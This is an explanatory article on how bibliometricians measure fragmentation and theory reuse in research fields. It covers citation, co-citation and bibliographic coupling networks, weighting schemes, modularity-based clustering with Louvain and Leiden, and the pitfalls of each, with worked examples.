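# Bibliometric Measures of Fragmentation and Theory Reuse in Research Fields

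## What it means for a research field to be fragmented

A research field is fragmented when its researchers form groups that have little to do with one another. Scholars of bibliometrics, the quantitative study of publications and the citations between them, try to measure fragmentation by looking at which researchers publish together, which earlier texts they cite, which words appear in their titles and abstracts, and which theories they apply. A computer can count these features across millions of papers, but the counts are indirect evidence, and much of the difficulty is knowing which kind of separation a given count can detect.

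People measure fragmentation because they worry that findings will not build on one another. Newig, Rose and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking scientific progress in the social sciences* that philosophers and sociologists of science mostly see progress as cumulative, with later researchers testing and refining earlier findings and developing more general explanations from them. Newig and colleagues regard fragmentation as the opposite of cumulation. A group that does not read another group's work may miss the refutation of a claim it still relies on, or measure the same thing on a scale that makes the groups' results impossible to compare. It may also repeat work the other group has done. Varga (2019), in *Shorter Distances between Papers over Time are Due to More Cross-Field References*, lists unnecessary parallel discoveries among the harms of fragmentation.

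A field can publish a great deal and still be fragmented. *From Papers to Progress* (2026) raises this concern about software engineering, which has plenty of researchers and papers. Researchers there complain that earlier work is hard to build on and that the field rewards novelty over consolidation. The paper attributes these problems to how the field produces, represents and connects its results, not to a lack of effort.

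It is not settled whether fragmentation slows a field down. Fields with many rival schools do seem to advance more slowly, but *On Disciplinary Fragmentation and Scientific Progress* (Balietti, Mäs and Helbing, 2015) gives several possible explanations. Progress may prevent fragmentation, because fields that reach agreement early never split into schools. Fragmentation may hold back progress by stopping ideas from spreading. Or some outside condition, such as scarce funding, may both slow research and set teams against each other. Bringing the groups together would speed up the field only if fragmentation itself were part of the cause. Balietti and colleagues conclude that it is, based on a computer model in which a hundred simulated scientists look for one correct answer. Newig and colleagues quote that conclusion as a finding about scientific disciplines, but a simulation alone can't establish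 that. The effect is hard to test in real fields because progress is harder to measure than clustering in citations.

### Four conditions under one word

Researchers use "fragmentation" and its near-synonym "silo" for different things. Newig and colleagues worry about silos in the sense of theories whose proponents rarely engage with one another. *Knowledge Transfer, Knowledge Gaps, and Knowledge Silos in Citation Networks* (2024) uses "silo" for a research area with few citation links to other areas. A field can have either problem without the other, and at least four conditions need separate names.

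Groups in the same field may fail to cite each other because they do not know each other's work, because they are rivals, or because neither has anything the other needs. Such groups may still draw on the same older literature, so bibliometricians also count indirect links: co-citation, where later papers cite two works together, and bibliographic coupling, where two papers cite the same earlier work.

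Two groups may also fail to work together, meaning that no paper has authors from both. Missing co-authorship is weak evidence of whether people know each other or read each other's work. Most scientists know more colleagues than they write with, as Wallace, Larivière and Gingras (2011) point out in *A small world of citations?*, and on papers with very long author lists some co-authors may never have met. Wallace and colleagues call a citation "distant" when it goes to someone outside the citing authors' recent co-authors and those people's own co-authors. Such citations can link subgroups that have no co-authorship ties.

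Differences in vocabulary are a separate matter. Two groups may study the same phenomenon under different names, so a search for one group's terms misses the other's papers. Colavizza (2018), in *A diachronic study of historiography*, treats shared references and shared vocabulary as separate things to measure, and suggests that historians could keep sharing words and narratives while their references become less similar. Relabeling an old idea can also affect citation, because later authors tend to cite papers that use the new label and stop citing the older ones. Newig and colleagues discuss this pattern as "pseudo-novelty".

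The remaining condition concerns theories more than groups. *Theory, the Final Frontier?* (2017) defines a theory as a systematic explanatory scheme on a larger scale than the patterns it accounts for. Some theories are used only by their originators. Psychologists call this the toothbrush problem, after a remark that researchers treat other people's theories like other people's toothbrushes, as unfit for their own use. Tenure committees, funders and editors make the problem worse by asking for original theories that owe nothing to other people's. Small theories then multiply, although progress would require researchers to abandon the weaker ones and merge the rest into larger ones. A theory has outside use if it is applied or tested in a paper that shares no author with the publication that introduced it. A theory without outside use may well be cited, since many papers can mention a theory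 in their introductions without applying or testing it.

A hypothetical example shows how the four differ. Suppose two laboratories, one in Porto and one in Leeds, study how sleep affects memory, and each has ten recent papers. No one in the Porto laboratory has written a paper with anyone in the Leeds laboratory. Yet all twenty papers cite the same thirty works: six earlier papers from Porto, six from Leeds and eighteen by other people. Both laboratories use the same technical terms, and both test a theory that came from a third laboratory, in Osaka. A map of collaboration would show two separate groups, while a map of citations or vocabulary would show one. The theory is also used well outside Osaka.

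If each laboratory dropped the other's six papers from its reference lists, neither would cite the other, but their lists would still have eighteen works in common out of twenty-four. If they instead kept their original references, but Leeds began to write "offline learning" for what Porto calls "consolidation", someone comparing words would find two literatures where someone comparing references would find one. Porto and Leeds might also keep all their shared references and terms and cite the Osaka theory in every introduction, but never test it.

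### Nodes, links and weights

To compare such cases, bibliometricians draw the literature as a network. A node is a point that represents a paper, person, institution or journal. A link is a line between two nodes, and whoever builds the network must define what counts as a link. In a citation network, each link has a direction, from the citing paper to the cited paper. In a co-authorship network, an undirected link joins two people who have written a paper together.

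The choice of nodes and links determines which of the four conditions a network can reveal. A co-authorship network of the sleep researchers would have shown the gap between Porto and Leeds but not their shared reading. In *Scholarly network similarities*, Yan and Ding compared six kinds of scholarly network and interpreted one of the main differences among them as a contrast between social and cognitive ties. They recommend combining several kinds.

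Links also differ in strength, which is expressed as a number called a weight. Two people who have written nine papers together might have a link of weight nine, while two who worked together on a single project might have a link of weight one. Weights matter because almost any two groups in a field will have something in common, if only a famous textbook. A network that is connected when every link counts may split into separate pieces when only the heavy links do. Colavizza therefore deletes all links below a certain weight, raises that threshold step by step, and counts the pieces each time.

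A component is a set of nodes that can all reach one another through a chain of links, and the giant component is the largest such set in the network. One link is enough to join two components. For example, a single paper with one author from Porto and one from Leeds would put both laboratories in the same component of the co-authorship network, even if they had no other contact. A cluster is a group of nodes with denser links among themselves than to the rest of the network. One component can contain many clusters, and researchers who call a field fragmented often mean that its clusters are weakly linked, even though a path still connects each cluster to every other.

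Whether a field appears fragmented depends on the corpus, the set of publications the researcher has chosen to represent the field. Historians value books highly, for instance, but many citation databases cover mostly journal articles. Two groups of historians who respond to each other in books could therefore appear unconnected in a corpus of articles.

### What a citation records

A citation records, at minimum, that an author acknowledged another text in a dated text of their own. Much citation analysis also assumes that knowledge flowed between the two, so that the citing author took a method, a finding or some other insight from the cited work and used it in their own. *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias* (Bornmann and Leibel, 2025) describes this assumption and connects it with the sociologist Robert Merton, who held that scientists should openly acknowledge the work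 they build on. This is a norm for how authors ought to cite, and they often don't follow it.

Citing a paper does not necessarily mean agreeing with it, understanding it or using it. An author may cite a paper in order to attack it. Some citations are quotation errors, where the cited work does not support the citing sentence, and some authors copy references from other people's lists without reading the works. Other citations are perfunctory, included out of routine and removable without loss to the argument, or persuasive, included to lend a claim authority or show allegiance to a school. Bornmann and Leibel report estimates of up to half of all citations for the perfunctory kind and up to 40 per cent for the persuasive. An earlier review, *What do citation counts measure?* (Bornmann and Daniel, 2008), concludes that people's motives for citing are not so varied or so random that citations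 stop being a reliable measure of impact, but notes that studies of these motives differ widely in design and that other researchers can hardly replicate their results.

How much perfunctory citations matter depends on the question. Bornmann and Leibel are concerned with research evaluation, where citations help decide who gets money and reputation, so a citation without influence gives credit to the wrong work. Such citations are less of a problem for mapping a field. Even a perfunctory citation is some evidence that researchers in Porto have heard of the work in Leeds, and if hundreds of papers from one group never cite the other, that needs explaining whatever the authors' motives were. For studying theory reuse the problem is serious, because citation data don't distinguish a passing mention of a theory from an application of it, and somebody has to read the paper to tell.

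The errors can also make two groups look either closer together or further apart than they are. Authors in many fields cite certain canonical papers to signal membership, as Newig and colleagues describe, and two groups that share only these citations will look too close. Careless or strategic omissions make groups look too far apart, since authors can know a rival's work well and not cite it. Bornmann and Leibel distinguish noise, the variation in authors' decisions about what to cite, from bias, a systematic preference for some works for reasons unrelated to their use. On a map, noise would tend to blur the boundary between two groups, while a bias towards authors one already knows would sharpen it.

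### Separation as a division of labour

Two groups can be far apart on an accurate map without anything being wrong. No one can follow all of a large literature, and according to Varga, specialised subfields divide knowledge and expertise into manageable units. For example, one group might design insecticide-treated nets against malaria while another sequences mosquito genomes. They share few references and have written no papers together, and both would get less done if each read everything the other wrote. The separation is a problem only when one group has something the other needs but doesn't hear about, such as when the geneticists find a mutation that protects mosquitoes from the insecticide on the nets and the net designers don't learn of it.

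Colavizza starts from a theory by the sociologist Stephan Fuchs, in which two properties of a field determine whether narrow work is harmless. Mutual dependence is the extent to which scholars need each other because they share a guiding theory, a set of questions or a central piece of equipment. Task uncertainty is how unpredictable the work and its outcomes are. When dependence is high and uncertainty is low, competition pushes researchers into ever narrower topics, but each result has a place in a common body of knowledge. Fuchs called this specialisation. He called a field fragmented when dependence is low and uncertainty is high, so that researchers narrow their topics in much the same way but have no common framework for their results. The sociologist Richard Whitley used the term "fragmented adhocracy" for such a field, where research is personal and loosely coordinated and nobody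 has to produce a contribution that fits into anyone else's. Links between groups can be sparse in both specialised and fragmented fields, so counting links is not enough to distinguish them.

In the simulation by Balietti and colleagues, all the scientists work on one question with one right answer, so the model cannot represent groups that stay apart because they are asking different questions. Agreement does not guarantee success in the model either, since in one run they describe, the whole population converged on an answer well away from the true one. Newig and colleagues, who want the social sciences to be far more cumulative than they are, concede that progress often thrives on the coexistence of diverse approaches, and that any decision about which bodies of knowledge to join involves a value judgement.

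High connectivity can also mislead, because the papers in a field could cite one another heavily while no one puts the results together. Varga notes that citation links would not reveal fragmentation that arises because the literature on a topic has grown too large for anyone to keep up with, or because researchers have no incentive to synthesise it and stick to their specialised studies.

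## Building a network from citations

To find out whether two groups of researchers cite each other, a bibliometrician first chooses a corpus and collects the reference list of every paper in it. The bibliometrician then decides what counts as a link between two papers and adjusts the link weights so that papers with very long reference lists don't dominate the network. A clustering program then groups the papers, often by maximising modularity, the share of links inside clusters beyond what chance would produce. A gap between two groups on the finished map may result from what the researchers read or from any of these choices.

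### Choosing the corpus

The simplest way to build a corpus is to search a database for keywords or take every paper from a list of journals. Van Eck and Waltman (2014) explain that both methods usually miss relevant papers, which may lack the chosen keywords or appear in other journals. Their program for exploring citation networks, CitNetExplorer, can instead start from a core set of papers and add those that cite the core or that the core cites. The user can require a minimum number of these links, say three, to exclude papers only loosely connected to the topic.

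Each method can bias a study of fragmentation. If two groups use different words for the same topic, such as "consolidation" and "offline learning", a keyword search can miss one group, and the map then has no gap because one side is missing. Expansion from a core only reaches papers that citations connect to the core, so the corpus will look well connected even if the field is fragmented. Anyone who suspects a split should choose core papers from both sides.

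The clusters also depend on the breadth of the corpus. In a corpus limited to malaria, papers on insecticide-treated nets and papers on mosquito genomes may form two clusters with few links between them. The same papers may form a single cluster in a corpus of all medicine, because they have more in common with each other than with papers on cardiology.

### The types of link

The simplest link is a direct citation from one paper to another. A co-citation link between two works is weighted by the number of later papers that cite both. Henry Small and Irina Marshakova each proposed co-citation links in 1973. A bibliographic coupling link between two papers is weighted by the number of references they share. The idea of bibliographic coupling goes back to Robert Fano in 1956, according to *Creativity in Science and the Link to Cited References* (2018), but became popular through M. M. Kessler's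 1963 paper.

In a small example, four recent papers, P1 to P4, cite four older ones, A to D. P1 cites A and B. P2 cites A, B and C. P3 and P4 each cite C and D. In the citation matrix below, a 1 means that the paper in that row cites the paper in that column.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| P2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| P3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| P4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Comparing columns gives the co-citation counts. A and B both have a 1 in the rows for P1 and P2, so their co-citation count is 2. The count is also 2 for C and D, and it is 1 for A and C and for B and C. No paper cites D together with A or B. Comparing rows gives the coupling. P1 and P2 share two references, as do P3 and P4. P2 shares one reference, C, with each of P3 and P4, while P1 shares none with P3 or P4.

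Matrix multiplication makes all these comparisons at once. If **M** is the citation matrix (most texts call it **A**) and **M**ᵀ is **M** with its rows and columns swapped, then **M**ᵀ**M** contains the co-citation counts and **MM**ᵀ the coupling counts. The diagonal of **M**ᵀ**M** shows how many times each older paper was cited, and the diagonal of **MM**ᵀ shows the length of each reference list.

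Coupling depends on what the linked papers' own authors chose to cite, whereas co-citation depends on the choices of later authors, who may belong to neither group. An outsider's review article that cites both Porto and Leeds creates a co-citation link between them even if neither laboratory has read the other's work. Coupling is therefore better evidence of shared reading, and co-citation is better evidence of whether anyone else sees the two bodies of work as related.

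Author co-citation, which Howard White and Belver Griffith introduced in 1981, applies the same idea to people by counting the papers that cite at least one work by each of two authors. If one person wrote both A and D and another wrote C, their count is 3, because P2, P3 and P4 each cite both people. The method merges everything a person has written into one node, so a researcher who changed topics can connect two unrelated literatures in the network.

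### Putting the weights on a common scale

Raw counts favour famous papers, which appear alongside almost everything. The usual correction is the cosine, which divides the count for a pair by the square root of the product of the two papers' totals:

cosine(i, j) = n(i, j) / √(n(i) × n(j))

For co-citation, n(i, j) is the number of papers that cite both works, and n(i) and n(j) are the numbers that cite each. Two papers cite A, three cite C, and one cites both, so the cosine of A and C is 1/√6, or about 0.41. The cosine of A and B is 2/√4, or 1, because every paper that cites one also cites the other. C and D are also cited together twice, but their cosine is only about 0.82 because P2 cites C without D. For coupling, n(i, j) is the number of references two papers share, and n(i) and n(j) are the lengths of their reference lists.

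Many methods then discard links below some threshold. *Bibliometric Analysis of Scientific Publications on Blockchain Research and Applications* (2025) uses a method called Research Fronts, which puts all papers joined by co-citation cosines above the threshold into one cluster. A, B, C and D form a single cluster at a threshold of 0.4, but two clusters, A with B and C with D, at 0.5. Because changing the threshold alone can split a cluster, trying a series of thresholds, as Colavizza did, is a useful check on any reported split.

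An alternative to the cosine is to divide each link by the total weight of all the paper's links, as Waltman, Boyack and colleagues (2019) do in *A principled methodology for comparing relatedness measures for clustering publications*. P2 has a coupling link of weight 2 to P1 and links of weight 1 to P3 and P4, so its link to P1 becomes 2/4, or 0.5. P1 has no other links, so dividing the same link by P1's total gives 2/2, or 1. This correction is meant to stop fields with many citations, such as the life sciences, from producing systematically larger clusters than fields with few.

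Some researchers also remove the most cited references before measuring bibliographic coupling. Boyack and Klavans (2010), in *Co-Citation Analysis, Bibliographic Coupling, and Direct Citation*, removed references cited by more than 500 papers in their corpus, because such references tend to group unrelated papers together. This is sensible for mapping topics, but in a study of fragmentation it could exaggerate the distance between groups, since the works everyone cites may be the main thing a divided field still has in common.

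### When the links appear

A coupling link exists from the day the later of the two papers is published, and it never changes because their reference lists are fixed. Co-citation links take time to form because they depend on citations from later papers. Suppose a new paper, P5, cites B and D. It immediately has a coupling link to each of P1, P2, P3 and P4, and it creates the first co-citation link between B and D. P5 itself has no co-citation links until a later paper cites it together with another paper. In a direct citation network, a new paper starts with links to the older papers it cites, if they are in the corpus, and gains more as later papers cite it.

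Waltman and colleagues counted the papers without any links in three fields, using papers from 2007 to 2016:

| Share of papers with no links | Cell biology | Condensed matter physics | Economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct citation | 8.5% | 12.3% | 11.0% |
| Bibliographic coupling | 0.5% | 1.0% | 4.3% |
| Co-citation | 13.5% | 20.0% | 30.7% |

Nearly a third of the economics papers would look completely isolated on a co-citation map, compared with only one in 23 on a coupling map. A young research group is especially likely to look isolated under co-citation because most of its papers are recent. Boyack and Klavans avoided this problem by clustering the older, cited papers first and then assigning recent papers to those clusters according to their reference lists, which placed 98.4 per cent of their corpus.

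The slowness of co-citation can also be useful. *Quantifying the changing role of past publications* (2016) points out that a dying field gradually disappears from a co-citation network, while its coupling links stay the same. To check whether two literatures are drifting apart, one could therefore build separate co-citation networks from papers published in 2010 to 2014 and in 2020 to 2024, and see whether the later papers still cite the two literatures together.

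### Which links give the best clusters

Co-citation became the standard method in the 1970s partly because computing power was limited. Klavans and Boyack (2015) recount in *Which type of citation analysis generates the most accurate taxonomy* that the first map of all science, from 1974, contained only 1,832 highly cited papers. Direct citation would have required clustering several hundred thousand papers, which computers of the time could not do. Once computers could handle all three link types at scale, researchers began to test which worked best, and their results have conflicted.

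Boyack and Klavans (2010) clustered 2,153,769 biomedical papers from 2004 to 2008 with each link type. They tested whether papers in a cluster used more similar words than papers in a random group of the same size, and whether papers that acknowledged the same research grant ended up together. Coupling did best on both tests, followed closely by co-citation, with direct citation last. On the wording test, coupling scored 0.0860, co-citation 0.0817 and direct citation 0.0614. A hybrid that treated words in titles and abstracts as extra references scored slightly higher than coupling, at 0.0875. Direct citation also left 7,387 two-paper clusters with no citation link to any other cluster, which someone studying fragmentation could easily mistake for isolated research.

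Klavans and Boyack reversed this ranking in their 2015 paper, which a journal published in 2017. This time the direct citation map covered 48.5 million documents, built from 17 years of papers and the works they cited. They tested the maps against the reference lists of 37,207 papers from 2010 with at least 100 references each. They assumed that such a long list covers a single topic, so an accurate map should keep most of it in one cluster. For each list, they squared the share of references in each cluster and added the squares. A list entirely in one cluster scores 1, and a list split evenly between two scores 0.5. On maps with about 100,000 clusters, direct citation had the highest score for 86.1 per cent of the papers and coupling for 13.7 per cent.

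Klavans and Boyack attribute the reversal to the earlier study's five-year window, which they consider too short for papers to build up many direct citations to one another. But the later test also favoured direct citation because it measured accuracy by counting direct citations, a circularity they acknowledge. The coupling map's limited coverage also lowered its score. It was built from a single year of papers and contained only 5.7 million documents, and any reference missing from a map counted as a separate cluster.

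Waltman and colleagues avoided the circularity by using text similarity to evaluate citation clusters. Coupling performed better than direct citation in all three of their fields, even with ten years of papers, and co-citation came last. They also tried extended direct citation, which adds outside papers that have citation links to at least two papers in the corpus. It performed as well as coupling or slightly better. Much of direct citation's weakness therefore seems to come from leaving out links to papers outside the corpus.

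None of these tests measured whether the gaps between clusters were real. A text-based test gives a map a higher score for grouping papers on the same topic. If two rival schools study the same topic and ignore each other, a map that correctly separates them will score worse than one that merges them. The rankings are therefore a good guide to which links identify topics, but a weaker one for finding groups that don't read each other.

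Researchers have also compared citation links with links based on text. *Multiplex coupling* (2026) summarises a 2020 study by Boyack and Klavans of nine million biomedical documents, in which a hybrid of direct citation and text gave the most accurate clusters. Citation-based and text-based clusters differed more in what they contained than in accuracy.

In *Topic Is Not Agenda*, Yoo (2026) measured how often papers with similar text fall into the same citation cluster. He clustered 3.58 million papers by citation, once into subfields and once into much narrower research agendas. For each paper in a sample of 1.6 million, he found the ten papers with the closest text embeddings. A text embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from the title and abstract so that similar texts get similar lists. Across four embedding models, 45 to 52 per cent of the closest papers were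 in the same subfield as the sampled paper, but only 15 to 21 per cent shared its research agenda.

Yoo treats this as a failure of the embeddings, but some of it may come from the size of the clusters. Agendas with more than one paper contained 19 papers on average, and only about 45 per cent of the clustered papers were in the sample. A typical agenda therefore had eight or nine papers in the sample, so even a perfect method could not have filled ten places from it. Some of the mismatches may also be papers on the same question by people who cite different literatures, which is what a study of fragmentation is meant to find.

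The choice between text and citations also affects which topics a map can represent, but Bascur and Verberne (2026), in *Science maps created exclusively with section-specific citations*, report from their earlier work that both kinds of map capture diseases and organisms well and geographical locations badly. A split between researchers who study the same disease in different countries could therefore be hard to see on either.

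### Gaps that come from missing data

In the example with P1 to P4, a single reference, from P2 to C, connects the two halves of the network. If a database fails to record it, the network splits into one component with P1, P2, A and B and another with P3, P4, C and D, with no link of any type between them. The network also splits if P2 is missing from the corpus.

Citation networks often miss links involving books, since large databases such as Web of Science and Scopus cover few of them. Van Eck and Waltman explain that a book can still enter a network when indexed papers cite it, but its own references remain unknown, so it appears to cite nothing. Blog posts are covered no better, so an argument that two groups conduct only in blog posts may not appear in the network. Coupling that counts only indexed references also misses links, so two papers that share ten unindexed books and no articles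 will have no link.

Sampling removes links as well. Papers in Yoo's corpus averaged 40 to 50 references but only about nine direct citation links to other papers in the corpus, and about 17 per cent had none. When he tried to cluster this network, he got either one cluster containing most of the papers or many fragments of two or three papers each. He solved the problem by adding coupling and co-citation links, counted over all the references in a much larger database. He then dropped the papers that still had no links. This makes sense for testing embeddings, but in a study of isolation it would remove the most isolated papers.

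Bascur and Verberne give some idea of how losing citations affects a map. They compared networks built from the citations in only one section of each paper, such as the methods, with networks built from the citations in every section. The methods network kept 16 per cent of the citations. For nearly every category of topic, clusters from a single section matched the subject headings of a medical database less well than clusters from all sections did. They think the main reason is that the single-section networks had fewer citations.

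### Repairing gaps with text similarity

Vu, Buchholz and colleagues (2026), in *Reconnecting Fragmented Citation Networks with Semantic Augmentation*, tried to fill such gaps with links based on text. Their corpus was 662,369 Web of Science papers from 2000 to 2024 in mathematics and in operations research and management science, with 4,150,852 citation links. Leiden, a standard clustering algorithm, divided the papers into 33 clusters. Two of them, with 454,534 and 206,981 papers, corresponded closely to the two subjects. The other 31 had between 8 and 148 papers each, 854 in all.

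To find out why these clusters stood apart, Vu and colleagues traced the 15,559 references in their papers. Web of Science covered 10,502 of the cited works. Only 2,704 of those fell within 2000 to 2024, and 2,665 became links in the network. The largest loss, 7,798 references, came from the study's choice of years. Mathematicians who cite a theorem from 1975 would look cut off from mathematics because the corpus started in 2000.

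The repair added links from each of the 854 papers to the papers with the most similar titles and abstracts. The number of clusters fell from 33 to 9 with 10 such neighbours per paper, and to 6 with 100. With 1,000, only the two large clusters were left. The paper is inconsistent about whether the neighbours came from the whole corpus or only from the 854. They must have come from the whole corpus, because the version with 1,000 neighbours has 834,773 text links, and 854 papers can form only 364,231 pairs.

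Vu and colleagues conclude that text links can reconnect a network without blurring the boundary between disciplines, but their evidence for this is weak. They show that the share of papers from the main subject hardly changed in either large cluster, going from 98.0 to 97.1 per cent in mathematics and from 86.4 to 89.4 per cent in operations research. However, the 854 papers are only 0.13 per cent of the corpus, so these shares would barely have moved even if the algorithm had misplaced all of them. The disappearance of the small clusters at the highest setting is also unsurprising, because each of their papers received 1,000 text links in a network that averaged 12 or 13 citation links per paper. The trace of lost references is much better evidence that the small clusters were artefacts.

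Using text similarity to fill in missing citation links is risky in a study of fragmentation. If two groups wrote about the same problem and never cited each other, text links would connect them and hide the split. It is safer to keep the text links in a separate network and use them to find pairs of papers that are similar in wording but far apart in the citation network. Someone can then check the full reference lists of those papers to see whether the database missed a citation or there was none.

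## Finding clusters in a citation network

Most clustering programs score possible divisions of a network into clusters and search for the division that scores highest. The best-known score is modularity, usually written Q, which Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced in 2004.

### Modularity

The formula for modularity is

Q = Σ[w_c/m − (d_c/2m)²]

The sum runs over all the clusters. Here m is the total weight of the links in the network, w_c is the weight of the links with both ends in cluster c, and d_c is the sum of the link weights of every paper in the cluster, including links that lead out of it. The first term is the share of link weight inside the cluster, and the second is the share expected by chance. If a fraction d_c/2m of all link ends belongs to the cluster and the ends pair up at random, both ends of a link fall in the cluster with probability (d_c/2m)².

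The co-citation network of the older papers A to D has links A-B with weight 2, A-C with weight 1, B-C with weight 1 and C-D with weight 2, so the total link weight, m, is 6. If the clusters are {A, B} and {C, D}, each has an internal link of weight 2. The link weights at A and B add up to 3 + 3 = 6, and those at C and D to 4 + 2 = 6. Q is therefore 2 × [2/6 − (6/12)²], or 4/6 − 1/2, which is about 0.17. Two-thirds of the link weight lies inside the clusters, compared with the half expected by chance. A single cluster of all four papers scores 0, as it does in any network, and moving C into the cluster with A and B gives −0.06.

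### The Louvain and Leiden algorithms

The number of possible divisions grows exponentially with the size of the network, so no program can try them all. The Louvain algorithm, which Vincent Blondel and colleagues published in 2008, takes a shortcut:

1. Every paper starts in a cluster of its own.
2. The program visits the papers in turn and moves each one to the neighbouring cluster that raises Q the most, or leaves it in place if no move raises Q. It keeps going until no single move helps.
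3. It collapses each cluster into one node and adds up the links between clusters.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 on the smaller network until Q stops rising.

In the example, Q starts at −0.26, with each of the four papers in its own cluster. If the program visits A first, joining B raises Q by 0.21 and joining C leaves it unchanged, so A joins B. B stays where it is. Joining A and B would not raise Q for C, but joining D raises it by 0.22, so C joins D. The program then collapses each pair into a single node. Merging the two nodes would lower Q by 0.17, so the program stops.

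Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, found a serious fault in the Louvain algorithm. Suppose a cluster consists of two groups of papers that only a review article connects. The program may later move the review article to another cluster where it has more links. Moving any one of the remaining papers may not improve the clustering, so the program keeps them together even though no link joins the two groups. Once the program has collapsed the cluster into a single node, it cannot separate the groups again.

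Louvain often produces clusters that are internally disconnected. After one run on a Web of Science citation network, more than 5 per cent of the clusters had this problem. When Traag and colleagues ran Louvain repeatedly on a network of computer science co-authors, starting each run from the previous result, the figure reached 16 per cent, even though Q went up. In a study of fragmentation, such a cluster would hide a split, because two groups with no links to each other would count as one.

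The Leiden algorithm adds a step before collapsing clusters into nodes. Within each cluster, it starts again with every paper on its own and lets papers merge only with well-connected papers from the same cluster. If the cluster splits into two pieces, each piece becomes its own node, so the algorithm can separate them later. Traag and colleagues prove that every Leiden cluster is connected. This improvement barely shows in Q. On the Web of Science network, with 9.8 million papers, the best Q was 0.7951 for Leiden and 0.7911 for Louvain.

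### The resolution limit and the constant Potts model

Maximizing modularity can merge small groups that are plainly separate, and using Leiden does not fix this. Fortunato and Barthélemy (2007), in *Resolution limit in community detection*, give the example of 30 groups of five nodes arranged in a ring. Every node is linked to every other node in its group, and a single link joins each group to the next. Treating each group as its own cluster gives a Q of 0.876, but merging neighbouring groups into 15 pairs raises it to 0.888. The network has 330 links, and each group has 22 of the 660 link ends, so the expected number of links between any two groups by chance is 22 × 22/660, or about 0.73. Neighbouring groups have one link between them, which is more than expected, so merging them raises Q.

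As a network grows, the number of links expected by chance between two small groups falls. Fortunato and Barthélemy show that maximizing modularity can therefore merge two groups that share a single link if each has fewer than √(m/2) internal links, where m is the number of links in the network. That threshold is about 257 links in a network of 132,000 citations and about 7,800 in one of 122 million. A small school that forms its own cluster on a map of its field can therefore be merged with a neighbour on a map of all science.

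The constant Potts model avoids this by replacing the chance term with a fixed threshold. Its score is

H = Σ[w_c − γn_c(n_c − 1)/2]

where n_c is the number of papers in cluster c and n_c(n_c − 1)/2 is the number of pairs they form. The analyst chooses γ, the resolution parameter. Roughly speaking, the average link weight per pair should be at least γ inside a cluster and below γ between clusters. In the example, the two pairs score 4 − 2γ, one big cluster scores 6 − 6γ, and four separate papers score 0. The best division is one cluster if γ is below 0.5, two clusters if it is between 0.5 and 2, and four if it is above 2.

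This formula does not include the size of the rest of the network. If an analyst takes only the papers in some of the best division's clusters and divides them again, those same clusters are still the best division of those papers. *Axioms for Distanceless Graph Partitioning* (2023) cites a proof that the Potts model has this property and modularity does not.

The analyst still has to choose γ, and one value may not suit the whole network. Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011), in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection*, used artificial networks with known clusters of very different sizes to test a version of modularity that also has a resolution parameter. Low settings merged the small clusters and high settings split the large ones. No setting recovered them all, even where other methods did so easily. They suspect that any method that optimises a single score for the whole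 network has this problem. It could affect the Potts model too. In a group of ten papers with 20 links between them, 44 per cent of the pairs are linked, but in a group of 1,000 papers with ten links each, only 1 per cent are. A γ high enough to keep small, dense groups apart would break up the large one.

Analysts sometimes choose a resolution without describing it as a choice. *A new approach for detecting scientific specialties from raw cocitation networks* (Wallace, Gingras and Duhon, 2008) recommends Louvain because it leaves the user no decision about which clusters to identify. But Louvain produces a coarser set of clusters each time it collapses the network, and the paper keeps only the first and finest set because it best matched scientific specialties. An analyst who claims that a field has seven schools should also report the number of clusters at other resolutions.

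### High scores and isolated schools

Programs that draw co-citation maps, such as CiteSpace, usually report a silhouette score along with Q. The silhouette measures how much closer an item is to its own cluster than to the nearest other one. If a is its average distance from the other members of its cluster, and b is its average distance from the members of the nearest other cluster, then

s = (b − a)/max(a, b)

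The score runs from −1 to 1, and the program averages it over each cluster or over the whole network.

Many authors read high values of both scores as evidence that a field consists of isolated schools. In *Artificial Intelligence in Concrete Materials*, Li and Radlińska (2022) used CiteSpace to map the works cited by 389 articles. They report a Q of 0.8867 and a mean silhouette of 0.9557. All five main clusters scored above 0.7, which they take as the threshold for highly isolated clusters. They conclude that researchers in the field do not cite relevant work outside their own clusters.

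The small example shows that a high silhouette does not guarantee well-separated clusters. With 1 minus the co-citation cosine as the distance, the silhouette is 1 for A and B, 0.69 for C and 0.82 for D. The mean is 0.88, well above the threshold, although a third of the link weight runs between the two clusters and one of the four citing papers cites works from both.

High scores can also come from reference lists that barely overlap. Suppose each of ten papers cites 30 works, and no work appears in more than one list. The co-citation network then consists of ten separate blocks, with a Q of 0.9 and a silhouette of 1 for every work. The scores would be the same even if each paper cited the one before it, which would show that researchers were reading their colleagues' work. Q also depends on the number of clusters, not just on how separate they are, so a field with two equally large schools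 that never cite each other's literature would have a Q of only 0.5 if the program found just those two clusters.

Some of the clusters in the concrete study look like products of individual reference lists. One contains 46 works cited by only two articles, both by the same pair of researchers. Three others come from the reference lists of five, six and eight articles. Age may also explain part of the separation between clusters. Their average publication years range from 1996 to 2011, and authors may rarely cite works from such different periods together.

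Li and Radlińska's tables also contain a counterexample to their conclusion. Two of the five articles that cite the cluster on neural networks and durability are prominent members of the cluster on compressive strength. Co-citation scores cannot show these citations between clusters, so to find out whether researchers ignore other groups, one has to count the citations from each group's papers to the others'.

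A field with a low Q can still have distinct specialties. Wallace and colleagues first tried Louvain on 24 authors whom earlier researchers had picked from two fields, and Q was about 0.31. They acknowledge that picking authors this way makes a good division almost unavoidable. They then took the 100 most cited authors in physics journals from 1905 to 1911, when physicists cited nearly all the leading authors together. Q fell to about 0.023, but the clusters still matched specialties that historians would recognise. The most typical title words were "relativity" and "radiation" in one cluster and "gases" and "pressure" in another.

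### Clusters in random networks

Researchers often treat a modularity Q above 0.3 or 0.4 as a sign of real clusters. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2004), in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, show that networks with no built-in groups can reach such values. They consider a network of 200 nodes where each pair has a 2 per cent chance of a link, which gives about 400 links. A random division into seven equal groups would put about eight links inside each group, but the best division puts about 36 there, which makes Q roughly 0.49.

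Such a division exists because there are so many to choose from. Links fall unevenly by chance, and a program that searches a vast number of divisions will find one that takes advantage of the unevenness. The effect is strongest when links are sparse. Guimerà and colleagues give an approximate formula for the highest Q in a random network:

Q ≈ (1 − 2/√S)(2/k)^(2/3)

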